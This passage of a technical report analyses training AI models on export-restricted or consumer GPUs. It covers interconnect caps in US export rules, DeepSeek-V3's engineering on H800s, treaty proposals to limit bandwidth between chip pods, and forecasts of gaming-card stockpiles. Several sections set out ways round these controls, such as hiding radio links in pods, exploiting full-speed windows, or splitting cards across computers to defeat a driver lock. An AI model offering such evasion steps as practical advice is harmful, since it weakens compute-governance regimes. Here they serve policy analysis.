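Larger models should be easier in one respect, because the square-cube law applies here too. The compression may also improve with size. Avraham and colleagues used 40 directions for a model 2,048 numbers wide and only 51 for one 5,120 wide, though they caution that two models don't establish a trend.

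Memory limits this, as in the worked example. A model the size of Covenant-72B would need about 80 stages as large as Pluralis-8B's middle ones, and every sequence would have to cross the internet twice at each boundary between stages. Larger stages would reduce the number of crossings, but new workers would take longer to download them and weight exchanges would fail more often.

Adding more cards to each stage also has a limit. The last stage limited the speed of the whole run, but Pluralis chose not to give it more cards because additional copies of that stage would have drifted further apart and slowed learning more than they sped up processing. A shortage of volunteers was not the reason, since 404 of the 612 clients that asked to join never got in.

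The system also depends on its operator. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes", which held the first and last stages and did all the averaging. Pluralis checks that contributors are running an unmodified program before admitting them, but Pluralis' *Agora* lists defences against deliberate disruption of training by participants as future work.

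## Link limits in policy: the H800 chip and limits between groups of chips

For about a year, US export law in effect capped the links between chips sold to China. Under a rule of October 2022, a chip needed a licence for China only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions of its best data-centre chips with slower NVLink but the same speed at AI arithmetic. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, then trained one of its leading models on 2,048 of these chips. That run is the best evidence of how a partial link cap affects large-scale training.

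### The 2022 threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) applied its licence requirement only to chips that met two conditions. The first was a transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second, added up over both directions and all the chip's connections except those to its working memory. The second was a performance score of at least 4,800. The score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800.

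Nvidia cut NVLink from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second to turn the A100 into the A800, and from 900 to 400 to turn the H100 into the H800. The table shows how the 2022 rule and its 2023 replacement apply to these chips and to a gaming card. The transfer rates are nominal and include both NVLink and the PCIe slot.

| Chip | Transfer rate, both directions (GB/s) | Performance score | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Licence for China, 2023 rule |
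|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 664 | 4,990 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 464 | 4,990 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 1,028 | 15,800 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 528 | 15,800 | No | Yes |
| RTX 4090 | 64 | 5,280 | No | Yes, unless the seller notifies BIS and BIS doesn't object |

The RTX 4090 also scored above 4,800. But because it lacked NVLink, its transfer rate was only about a tenth of the threshold, so it needed no licence under the 2022 rule.

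The threshold also covered chips "programmable to have" the higher rate, so a chip would still have needed a licence if a buyer could use new software to speed up its links to 600 gigabytes per second.

### Why BIS dropped the criterion

The replacement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect in November 2023. BIS had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In its summary of the new rule, BIS says that it removed interconnect bandwidth as a criterion because of public comments, recent technological developments and its analysis of how the old rule had affected national security. (One reply to a commenter in the rule itself says that BIS keeps the criterion, but the new limits don't contain it.)

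The new rule controls any chip with a score of at least 4,800, however slow its links. It also controls data-centre chips with a score of at least 1,600 if their performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Sellers can export somewhat weaker data-centre chips, which fall in a lower tier, after notifying BIS.

The density limit is meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily said the worry was that buyers would "take certain chips and string them together" to get similar performance. BIS had therefore stopped relying on slow links to keep chips from working together, at least in data centres.

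The rule is more lenient for gaming cards, whose legal limit now depends only on arithmetic speed. A chip neither designed nor marketed for data centres is exempt if it scores below 4,800. At 4,800 or above, the seller can export it to China after notifying BIS, provided BIS does not object within 25 days and the buyer is not a military user.

### DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, describe how DeepSeek's engineers fitted the model to this hardware. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Each machine had eight H800s and eight 400 gigabit InfiniBand adapters, one for each card. The reduced NVLink could carry 200 gigabytes per second in one direction, or about 160 in practice. Each adapter could carry 50, or about 40 in practice. Even after the cut, the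 links inside the machine were four times as fast as the network.

The cap most clearly affected tensor parallelism, which the team avoided in training because it was inefficient with the slower NVLink. DeepSeek-V3 is about 7,200 numbers wide, and each layer has nearly the same number of active parameters as a standard layer of that width. If eight cards shared every layer and each computed at 400 TFLOP/s, the worked example's formula implies that each would have to send about 87 gigabytes per second for communication to take no longer than computation.

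Communication would therefore take about 54 per cent as long as the computing on the H800, and about 24 per cent as long on an H100 that achieved the same share of its nominal NVLink speed. Tensor parallelism would still have worked on the H800, but with more than twice as much waiting as on the H100, and the team had other ways to divide the model.

It used pipeline parallelism and expert parallelism. Its pipeline schedule, called DualPipe, lets the cards compute while data is in transit. Expert parallelism places different experts on different cards, so each token's activations travel to the cards that hold its chosen experts, and the results travel back. Zhao and colleagues describe an arrangement with 256 experts on 64 cards in eight machines. Each token goes to eight of these experts and to one additional expert shared by all tokens.

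A token needs to cross the network only once for each machine that holds any of its eight experts, because NVLink can then carry it to the other cards in that machine. The team therefore divided the experts into eight groups, one per machine, and restricted each token to experts on at most four machines. This cuts the worst case from eight network crossings per token to four. The usual saving is smaller, because a token with eight randomly chosen experts would reach only 5.3 machines on average.

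This restriction made up for the slow network more than for the slow NVLink. A token that reached four machines had two experts on each, on average, so NVLink carried about twice as much of this traffic as the network. Even the reduced NVLink was four times as fast as the network, so it had spare capacity. The team also sent outgoing activations in 8-bit form, which halved their size.

Moving all this data during training occupied up to 20 of each graphics card's streaming multiprocessors, the blocks of circuitry that do its computing. These units passed data between the network and NVLink, added up results and converted number formats. An H100 has 132 of them, so if the H800 has the same number, up to about 15 per cent were unavailable for computing. Not all of this loss was due to the cap, because a cluster of H100s that spread its experts over several machines would need much of the same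 work.

Nobody trained the same model on H100s for comparison, so the cap's full effect on training is unknown. Nvidia's H100 servers also have eight network adapters, though Zhao and colleagues present the eight in the H800 servers as compensation for the slower NVLink. The restriction on the number of chips may have mattered more. DeepSeek's network design could connect up to 16,384 cards, but the company installed just over 2,000 because of what Zhao and colleagues call "policy and regulatory constraints".

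### Why the result doesn't transfer to gaming cards

DeepSeek-V3 shows that a company with skilled engineers can train a leading model on chips with less than half the usual NVLink speed. A much tighter cap could still hinder training. The next table compares DeepSeek's cluster with the gaming cards in the worked example.

| | H800 cluster | Gaming cluster on 10 gigabit Ethernet |
|---|---|---|
| Internal link, GB/s per card | 160 | 14.75 |
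| Network, GB/s per card | 40 | 0.16 |
| Internal link as a multiple of the network | 4 | 94 |
| Memory per card | 80 GB | 24 GB |

The gaming cards' internal link is about 11 times slower than the H800's, but their network is about 250 times slower. The slow network would make a design like DeepSeek's fail long before the link cap mattered. If each token goes to four machines, using one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back, it sends about 86 kilobytes per layer in the forward pass. Over 61 layers, the forward and backward passes together send roughly 10 megabytes per token.

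A machine with eight gaming cards at 100 TFLOP/s each could train DeepSeek-V3 on about 3,200 tokens per second, because each token takes about 250 billion operations. To keep up, it would have to send more than 30 gigabytes per second over the network, more than 25 times what a 10-gigabit port carries. Even the Puro-2B machines, with 400-gigabit adapters and the driver's restrictions lifted, exchanged data at only about 20 gigabytes per second.

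Memory is another obstacle. At the standard 16 bytes per parameter, the weights, gradients and optimizer states for 671 billion parameters take up 10.7 terabytes, enough to fill nearly 450 RTX 4090s before counting activations. DeepSeek's choice of method does carry over to consumer cards. Like the Puro-2B and MEPipe teams, DeepSeek gave up tensor parallelism for a pipeline when the internal links were too slow.

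### Fast links inside a group, slow links out of it

Other proposals restrict the traffic that leaves a group of chips without limiting the links inside a machine. BIS requested ideas of this kind in 2023. In a 2024 report for the research institute RAND, Kulp and colleagues discuss manufacturing chips as a "fixed set", whose members can exchange data quickly with one another but not with chips outside the set. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) outlines mechanisms that designers could build securely into AI hardware to serve policy goals.

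In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) adapt the fixed set to chips already in use. They imagine a treaty that bans very large training runs but lets companies keep serving finished models to users. Data centres would arrange their chips in pods of 128, with connections of 400 gigabits per second or more inside each pod and only 1 megabit per second between pods. Inspectors would check the cables and switches and leave cameras behind, but would not need to see code, data or model weights.

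The proposal relies on the difference in size between text and gradients. Scher and Thiergart calculate this difference for Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta trained mostly with one copy of the model on every 128 H100s.

1. With 16-bit gradients, each pod sends and receives about 810 gigabytes per training step. A step took 6.2 seconds, so ordinary data parallelism needs about 131 gigabytes per second in each direction.
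2. When a pod serves the finished model, only text has to pass in and out. Based on Meta's figures for 16 cards, a pod of 128 could read about 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less than training needs.
3. Low-communication training narrows the gap. Scher and Thiergart assume that replicas could synchronise a hundredth as often and send messages a hundredth of the size, which lowers the requirement for training to 13.1 megabytes per second.
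4. A limit of 125 kilobytes per second, or 1 megabit, would make even this kind of training about 100 times slower and still leave room for the text.

This limit is a thousandth of the speed of 1 gigabit Ethernet. At that speed, loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take 75 days, so the equipment would need a switch that occasionally allows full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours.

Pipeline parallelism between pods sends less data than ordinary data parallelism, so the paper analyzes it separately. For a model 5,000 numbers wide, a connection of 1 megabit per second can carry the activations of only 12.5 tokens per second. If compression made the activations 100 times smaller, the connection could carry 1,250 tokens per second, about 1/2,000 of the rate of Meta's cluster. At that rate, training on a trillion tokens would take 25 years. Pluralis has since used compression of about that strength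 in a real run, though this may have reduced quality.

### How well a limit between pods would hold

Scher and Thiergart call their allowance for low-communication training rough and a large source of error. They multiply the savings from two techniques that researchers had tested separately, and the evidence for one of these, compression, comes from fine-tuning. They expect the limits would have to change as methods improve, but think it unlikely that training will ever need as little traffic as text does.

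If a pod compressed Llama 3.1 405B's updates as Covenant AI did for Covenant-72B, each message would be about 11 gigabytes. Thirty inner steps would take about three minutes to compute, but uploading the result at 1 megabit per second would take about 25 hours. So the limit would stop training even with the heaviest compression used in a large run to date.

The occasional full-speed periods are a possible loophole. At 400 gigabits per second, a pod could exchange a full set of weights in about 16 seconds. In the 48 hours between such periods, it would run about 28,000 training steps on its own, whereas INTELLECT-1's replicas ran 100 steps between exchanges and Covenant-72B's ran 30. Quality falls as replicas train longer between exchanges, so this would probably work badly, but no published run has tried an interval this long.

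A single pod can also train large models by itself. At 400 TFLOP/s per card, a pod of 128 H100s could train the worked example's eight-billion-parameter model in under two days. In about 108 days, it could do as much computing as the whole Covenant-72B run, and in a year it could train a model of about 115 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. Because the limit prevents owners from combining pods, what they can train depends on the size of a pod as well as the speed of the connections between pods.

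The authors raise other difficulties:

- Operators could hide radio equipment in a pod. A connection as fast as a 5G phone's, about 500 megabits per second, might be enough for distributed training, so each pod may need a metal enclosure that blocks signals.
- Images and video need far more bandwidth than text, so many pods might have to serve text only.
- Future training may consist largely of models generating text for other models to learn from. A pod can do this without sending much data, so the limit would hardly slow it.
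- A government that left the treaty could quickly reconnect its pods. A limit built into the chips would be harder to reverse, but would not cover those already in use.

The figure of 1 megabit per second also depends on chip speed, because the connection has more time to deliver the data when the cards are slow. In the worked example's cluster, with Covenant AI's compression, each machine would download about 1.5 gigabytes per synchronisation, which takes 3.4 hours at 1 megabit per second. Five hundred inner steps would take 4.2 hours to compute, so the connection could keep up, though the model would probably learn less well than with fewer steps between exchanges. In a much larger group of such machines, the downloads would again take longer than the computing, because each machine must download every other machine's message.

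Gaming cards are also a poor fit for this kind of control. Inspectors can visit large data centres but not every office and home with a few graphics cards. A limit built into the card would have to distinguish training data from ordinary use, which is hard to do by volume because a game can send more data out of the card than training over a network does. Many laptops copy each finished frame of a game from the graphics card to a second graphics processor that runs the display. At 4K resolution and 60 frames per second, that is about 2 gigabytes per second, whereas a card that shares a 10 gigabit port with seven others sends only 0.16 gigabytes per second over the network.

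### The reported lock on the RTX 5090D

In 2025 Nvidia began selling the RTX 5090D, a version of the RTX 5090 for China. Before the launch, Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* described restrictions much stricter than a link cap. The card would supposedly lock itself after three seconds if it detected certain AI or cryptocurrency workloads, and would not work alongside another graphics card.

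The only source for this was one user's post on Chiphell, a Chinese hardware forum. The user didn't explain what happens when someone installs a second card. The user was also unclear about which AI work would trigger the lock, mentioning AI inference but making an exception for generative AI. The post doesn't establish that the cards Nvidia later sold had such a lock, so the claim is best treated as a rumour.

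Nvidia did not need a lock to comply with the 2023 rule, because reducing the 5090D's computing speed was enough. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia cut the card's advertised AI performance by 29 per cent, from the ordinary 5090's 3,352 trillion operations per second to 2,375 trillion. These figures are for 4-bit arithmetic and are doubled to account for sparsity, a technique for skipping zeros. The export score leaves out that doubling and multiplies the speed by the number of bits, so the 5090D scores 4,750, just under the limit of 4,800, and the ordinary 5090 scores about 6,700.

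If Nvidia did enforce such a lock through software, users might bypass it. Tom's Hardware reports that the company once limited cryptocurrency mining on its RTX 30 series and that users soon found ways around the limit.

A lock that worked only within one machine would also be easy to avoid, because an owner could put each card in its own computer. Each computer's driver would then detect only one card, which would exchange data with main memory as in Pluralis' system. On a 10 gigabit network, this could make training faster. If the worked example's 64 cards were in 64 computers and formed eight pipelines, each card would have its own network port. Exchanging gradients would take 2.8 seconds per step instead of 22.4, and the pipeline traffic would use less than a quarter of each port's capacity. The owner would have to buy 56 more computers and a larger network switch, so the lock would raise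 the price of the cluster without slowing it down.

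## Forecasts for clusters of thousands of consumer cards

No published training run appears to have used thousands of gaming cards at once. Puro-2B, apparently the largest published run on gaming cards alone, took about 1.6 × 10^22 operations on at most 96 cards. Pluralis' Node0 used more than 1,700 consumer cards over the course of the run but did only about a tenth as much computing. Training a leading model can take several thousand times as much computing as Puro-2B, so the prospects for gaming cards at that scale have to be estimated from forecasts and arithmetic.

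### A forecast of stockpiling in China

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, looked at how many gaming cards Chinese buyers could collect and what they could train with them. For IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, written before OpenAI released GPT-5, its researchers simulated three scenarios up to 2035:

- In the baseline scenario, buyers import cards legally and avoid provoking stricter export controls. IAPS considers this likely if the controls on Chinese chipmaking mostly work and policy on gaming cards doesn't change much.
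- In the massive investment scenario, buyers spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS calls this implausible, because US officials would probably respond, and treats it as an upper limit.
- In the improved enforcement scenario, buyers have less access to the market and have to get some of their cards through illicit trade.

IAPS concludes that a well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years, and that better policy and enforcement could cut the number to about a third. The stockpile would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly. Within five years, it could also supply the computing power IAPS expected GPT-5 to need, but it would not keep up with the leading developers.

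The forecast assumes that data-centre cards would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. IAPS attributes the gap mainly to gaming cards' slower arithmetic and memory bandwidth, the speed at which a card reads its own memory. It does not list the links between cards among the main reasons. That fits the MEPipe results, where slower arithmetic explained most of the gap. IAPS also expects problems with drivers, the shape of the cards and warranties, which it thinks a large engineering effort could solve.

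The estimate for 2025 looks reasonable. Judging by the run's batch size and step time, the B200 cards in the Covenant-72B run sustained about 540 TFLOP/s each, 2.8 times the 192 TFLOP/s of an RTX 5090 in Puro-2B's larger cluster. For the GB300, one of the best data-centre systems, NVIDIA reports 1,648 TFLOP/s per card on DeepSeek-V3, 8.6 times the 5090's figure. The models and software differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap may already exceed the fivefold one that IAPS forecast for 2035.

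### Supply since the forecast

Chinese buyers have lost some of the access that the baseline scenario assumed. After the US blocked the RTX 5090D, Nvidia released a weaker RTX 5090D V2 in August 2025, according to Asia Times. The new version has 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32. Chinese customs began blocking imports of the V2 on 15 May 2026, as the Chinese government pressed companies to buy domestic chips.

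The extent of the block is uncertain. In June, *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported that Colorful, which makes graphics cards with Nvidia's chips, denied that China had decided on a ban and said it was still making and selling the card. By November, China was running short of both export-compliant Nvidia cards and rented computing abroad, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). Asia Times notes that Chinese buyers could still get the RTX 5080, but that card has only 16 gigabytes of memory.

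Smuggled data-centre chips have been a more important source of computing power than IAPS's stockpile would have been in its early years. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the computing power in the country. Matching that median would take about 1.5 million RTX 5090s, at the speeds that INTELLECT-1's H100s and Puro-2B's 5090s reached.

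IAPS expected demand for gaming cards to depend mostly on how many AI chips China could make itself. That supply is still tight because Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, can't get enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory on data-centre cards. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Chinese developers therefore still have a reason to want gaming cards, even though their government is discouraging imports.

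### How much computing the cards could do

At 192 TFLOP/s per card, 1,000 RTX 5090s running for 100 days would perform:

1,000 × 192 trillion × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 operations

The next table shows the same calculation for training runs of different sizes. Epoch AI estimated the figures for GPT-4 and for a gigawatt data centre.

| Training run | Operations | RTX 5090s needed for 100 days |
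|---|---|---|
| Puro-2B | 1.6 × 10^22 | 10 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 290 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2,000 |
| GPT-4 | About 2 × 10^25 | 12,000 |
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10^26 | 60,000 |
| Run in a gigawatt data centre | 3 × 10^27 | 1.8 million |

This arithmetic supports IAPS's conclusion about GPT-4 by a wide margin. A stockpile of 300,000 cards could match the computing used to train GPT-4 in 100 days even if each card worked at 4 per cent of the speed in the table. A run with 60,000 cards would cost about $45 million at the Puro-2B team's hourly rate, excluding the network.

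The figure of 10^26 comes from Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less computing than this, including some of the most capable available. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the total includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training. A commenter there points out that the largest models could have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

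Anthropic's statement makes a large stockpile look more useful than it did when outsiders assumed leading models needed more computing. But Anthropic credits much of its recent progress to better algorithms, which a stockpile doesn't provide. The company now also recommends that regulation of large developers start at 10^25 operations instead of 10^26, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). By the table's figures, about 6,000 RTX 5090s could perform 10^25 operations in 100 days.

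### Why a real cluster would need longer

These card counts are minimums because they assume every additional card sustains 192 TFLOP/s. Puro-2B's cards had already slowed by about a fifth when the cluster grew from 24 cards to 96.

A run of 10^26 operations at 20 tokens per parameter would train a much bigger model, with about 912 billion parameters, on about 18 trillion tokens of text. A dense model of that size with a width of 20,000 would need 190 standard layers of 4.8 billion parameters each.

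The training records for one layer would take up 77 gigabytes, but a 5090 has 32, so a pipeline that puts whole layers on each card, as Puro-2B's did, would need changes. The simplest solution is for four cards to share each layer through tensor parallelism, the method most affected by the link cap. The cap does less harm here than in the worked example because the layers are wider. Each card must send about 6.4 gigabytes per second for communication to take no longer than computing. In the Puro-2B team's tests, four 5090s on one processor reached 16.33 gigabytes per second with the cap and 46.31 with peer-to-peer access.

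Each replica would need 760 cards, so 60,000 cards would hold 79 replicas. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek-V3's batch size as 63 million tokens. At that size, each replica would get about 195 sequences of 4,096 tokens per step, hardly more than the number of pipeline stages, so with the simplest schedule the cards would be idle half the time. Cutting each sequence into four slices, as in MEPipe, would reduce the idle time to about a fifth of the total.

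The cards would also have to recompute most of their activations, because the first stage may have to keep data for 190 sequences at once. Recomputing adds a third to the arithmetic and half to the traffic within layers. The table gives estimates for one training step on a 100-gigabit network, assuming that communication doesn't overlap with computing.

| Part of the step | With the cap | Without the cap |
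|---|---|---|
| Computing | 30 s | 30 s |
| Recomputing activations | 10 s | 10 s |
| Tensor parallelism within layers | 18 s | 6 s |
| Pipeline idle time | 14 s | 11 s |
| Combining gradients between replicas | 4 s | 3 s |
| Whole step | 76 s | 60 s |
| Whole run | 250 days | 200 days |

So the 100-day run would take about 200 days without the cap and 250 with it. These estimates are rough. The 192 TFLOP/s figure already includes some waiting in Puro-2B's run, which raises the totals slightly, but the totals leave out hardware failures and uneven loads. Better software could overlap some of the communication with computing.

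Instead of using tensor parallelism, the replicas could split the optimizer's records among themselves. Each card could then hold a whole layer's parameters and gradients, which would eliminate the heavy traffic inside the machine. But a replica would need only 190 cards, so there would be about four times as many replicas. Each would get a quarter as much text per step and sit idle half the time even with slicing, and each machine would have to exchange four times as many gradients. With the links capped, a step would take about 96 seconds, longer than with tensor parallelism.

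The cap hardly matters for a training run sized for 1,000 cards, which corresponds to a model of about 118 billion parameters. If the model's layers are 10,000 wide, the training state for one layer takes up 19 gigabytes and fits on one 5090. The cluster can therefore use pipeline parallelism inside each machine, and the cap affects only the path from the cards to the network adapter. On a 100 gigabit network, removing the cap would shorten a training step by about 3 per cent.

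Both examples use dense models, which suit gaming cards better than most current large models do. NVIDIA says that developers of leading models have converged on mixture-of-experts designs, and that communication increasingly determines how well training scales across thousands of cards. A mixture-of-experts model needs less computing per token but still has to store all its experts.

### Epoch AI's forecast for pooled computing

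Thousands of cards can also be pooled over the internet. Epoch AI judged in December 2025 that bandwidth was unlikely to limit such training soon, and that gathering enough computing power would be the harder problem.

Epoch AI bases its argument about bandwidth on INTELLECT-1, a training run that sent 8-bit numbers. It calculates that sending a quarter as many numbers, at 4 bits each, would allow a model eight times as large on the same connections. Larger models also train on more text, so the run could use about 64 times as much computing. Synchronising while the cards keep training could allow another doubling in model size. Epoch AI expects some loss of quality and acknowledges that nobody has tested all these methods together at scale.

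This reasoning covers only the connections between replicas. A model eight times as large would have 80 billion parameters, so on gaming cards it would face the same problem as Covenant-72B, because one replica would have to span at least five machines.

On computing power, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the largest runs overall had recently grown fivefold a year. The decentralised runs were still about 1,000 times smaller. If both trends continued, they would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the faster trend can last that long. It bases this on two comparisons:

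- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak. In 100 days, that would be about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly what GPT-4 took.
- Bitcoin miners have built about $30 billion worth of equipment and infrastructure. The same money would pay for a gigawatt data centre, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 operations.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, which would sustain their growth trend for three to six years. It doesn't expect them to catch up with leading developers this decade.

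The comparisons with Folding@home and Bitcoin are both loose. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report that Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics cards at its peak, but they warn that training is a very different kind of work and that the raw speeds don't carry over. Those cards were older, and the same number of RTX 5090s at Puro-2B's speed would do more than 20 times as much, although cards on home connections would be slower. The Bitcoin comparison shows how much money a decentralised network can attract, but mining machines can't train models.

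Runs published since then have fallen below the trend. The largest runs in Epoch AI's comparison took between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations. Covenant-72B, which was still training at the time of the comparison, finished within that range, and Pluralis-8B was smaller. Unless someone has trained a much larger model without publishing it, growth during 2026 was far below 20-fold.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds in a simulation that distributed training could exceed proposed compute thresholds, though less efficiently as runs grow.

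### How the constraints rank

The first constraint is the supply of cards. A buyer needs tens of thousands of them for a run of 10^26 operations, and better software can reduce that number only so far. Kryś and colleagues point out that low-communication training changes where the computing can take place but doesn't reduce how much a model needs.

If the builder uses ordinary Ethernet, the network between machines is the next bottleneck. With capped cards, the 60,000-card run would take about 250 days at 100 gigabits per second, about 340 days at 10 gigabits, and about five years at 1 gigabit. Synchronising less often would reduce only the gradient traffic, and with 79 replicas it could double or triple the computing needed, according to estimates for DiLoCo.

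Once the network is fast enough, memory per card becomes the main technical limit. Limited memory forces the cards in the example to recompute activations, share layers and form long pipelines, which together take up more than half of each training step under the cap. IAPS cites reports of Chinese workshops fitting gaming cards with more memory, which would ease all three problems.

Failures matter much more than in a small cluster. At the failure rate that MEPipe assumes for A100s, 60,000 cards would have one failure every 12 minutes. If each failure stopped the whole cluster for five minutes, the run would lose about 40 per cent of its time. Software that lets the other replicas continue when one fails could avoid most of this loss, because each replica would fail only about once every 16 hours.

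A smaller batch would also lengthen the run. Schaipp's formula gives a best batch of about 21 million tokens for this amount of text, a third of the size in the example. Each replica would then have fewer sequences to fill its pipeline, and the run would take about 370 days instead of 250.

The link cap matters less than any of these, though it is no longer negligible at this scale. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could pay more attention to networking equipment inside machines. In these examples, capping the links inside each machine lengthens a run on 60,000 gaming cards by about a quarter, mainly because the model's layers are too big for one card.

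Power is the smallest constraint for a large organisation. At 575 watts each, 60,000 RTX 5090s would draw about 35 megawatts, excluding cooling and the rest of the machines. Kryś and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2025 at well over 100 megawatts.
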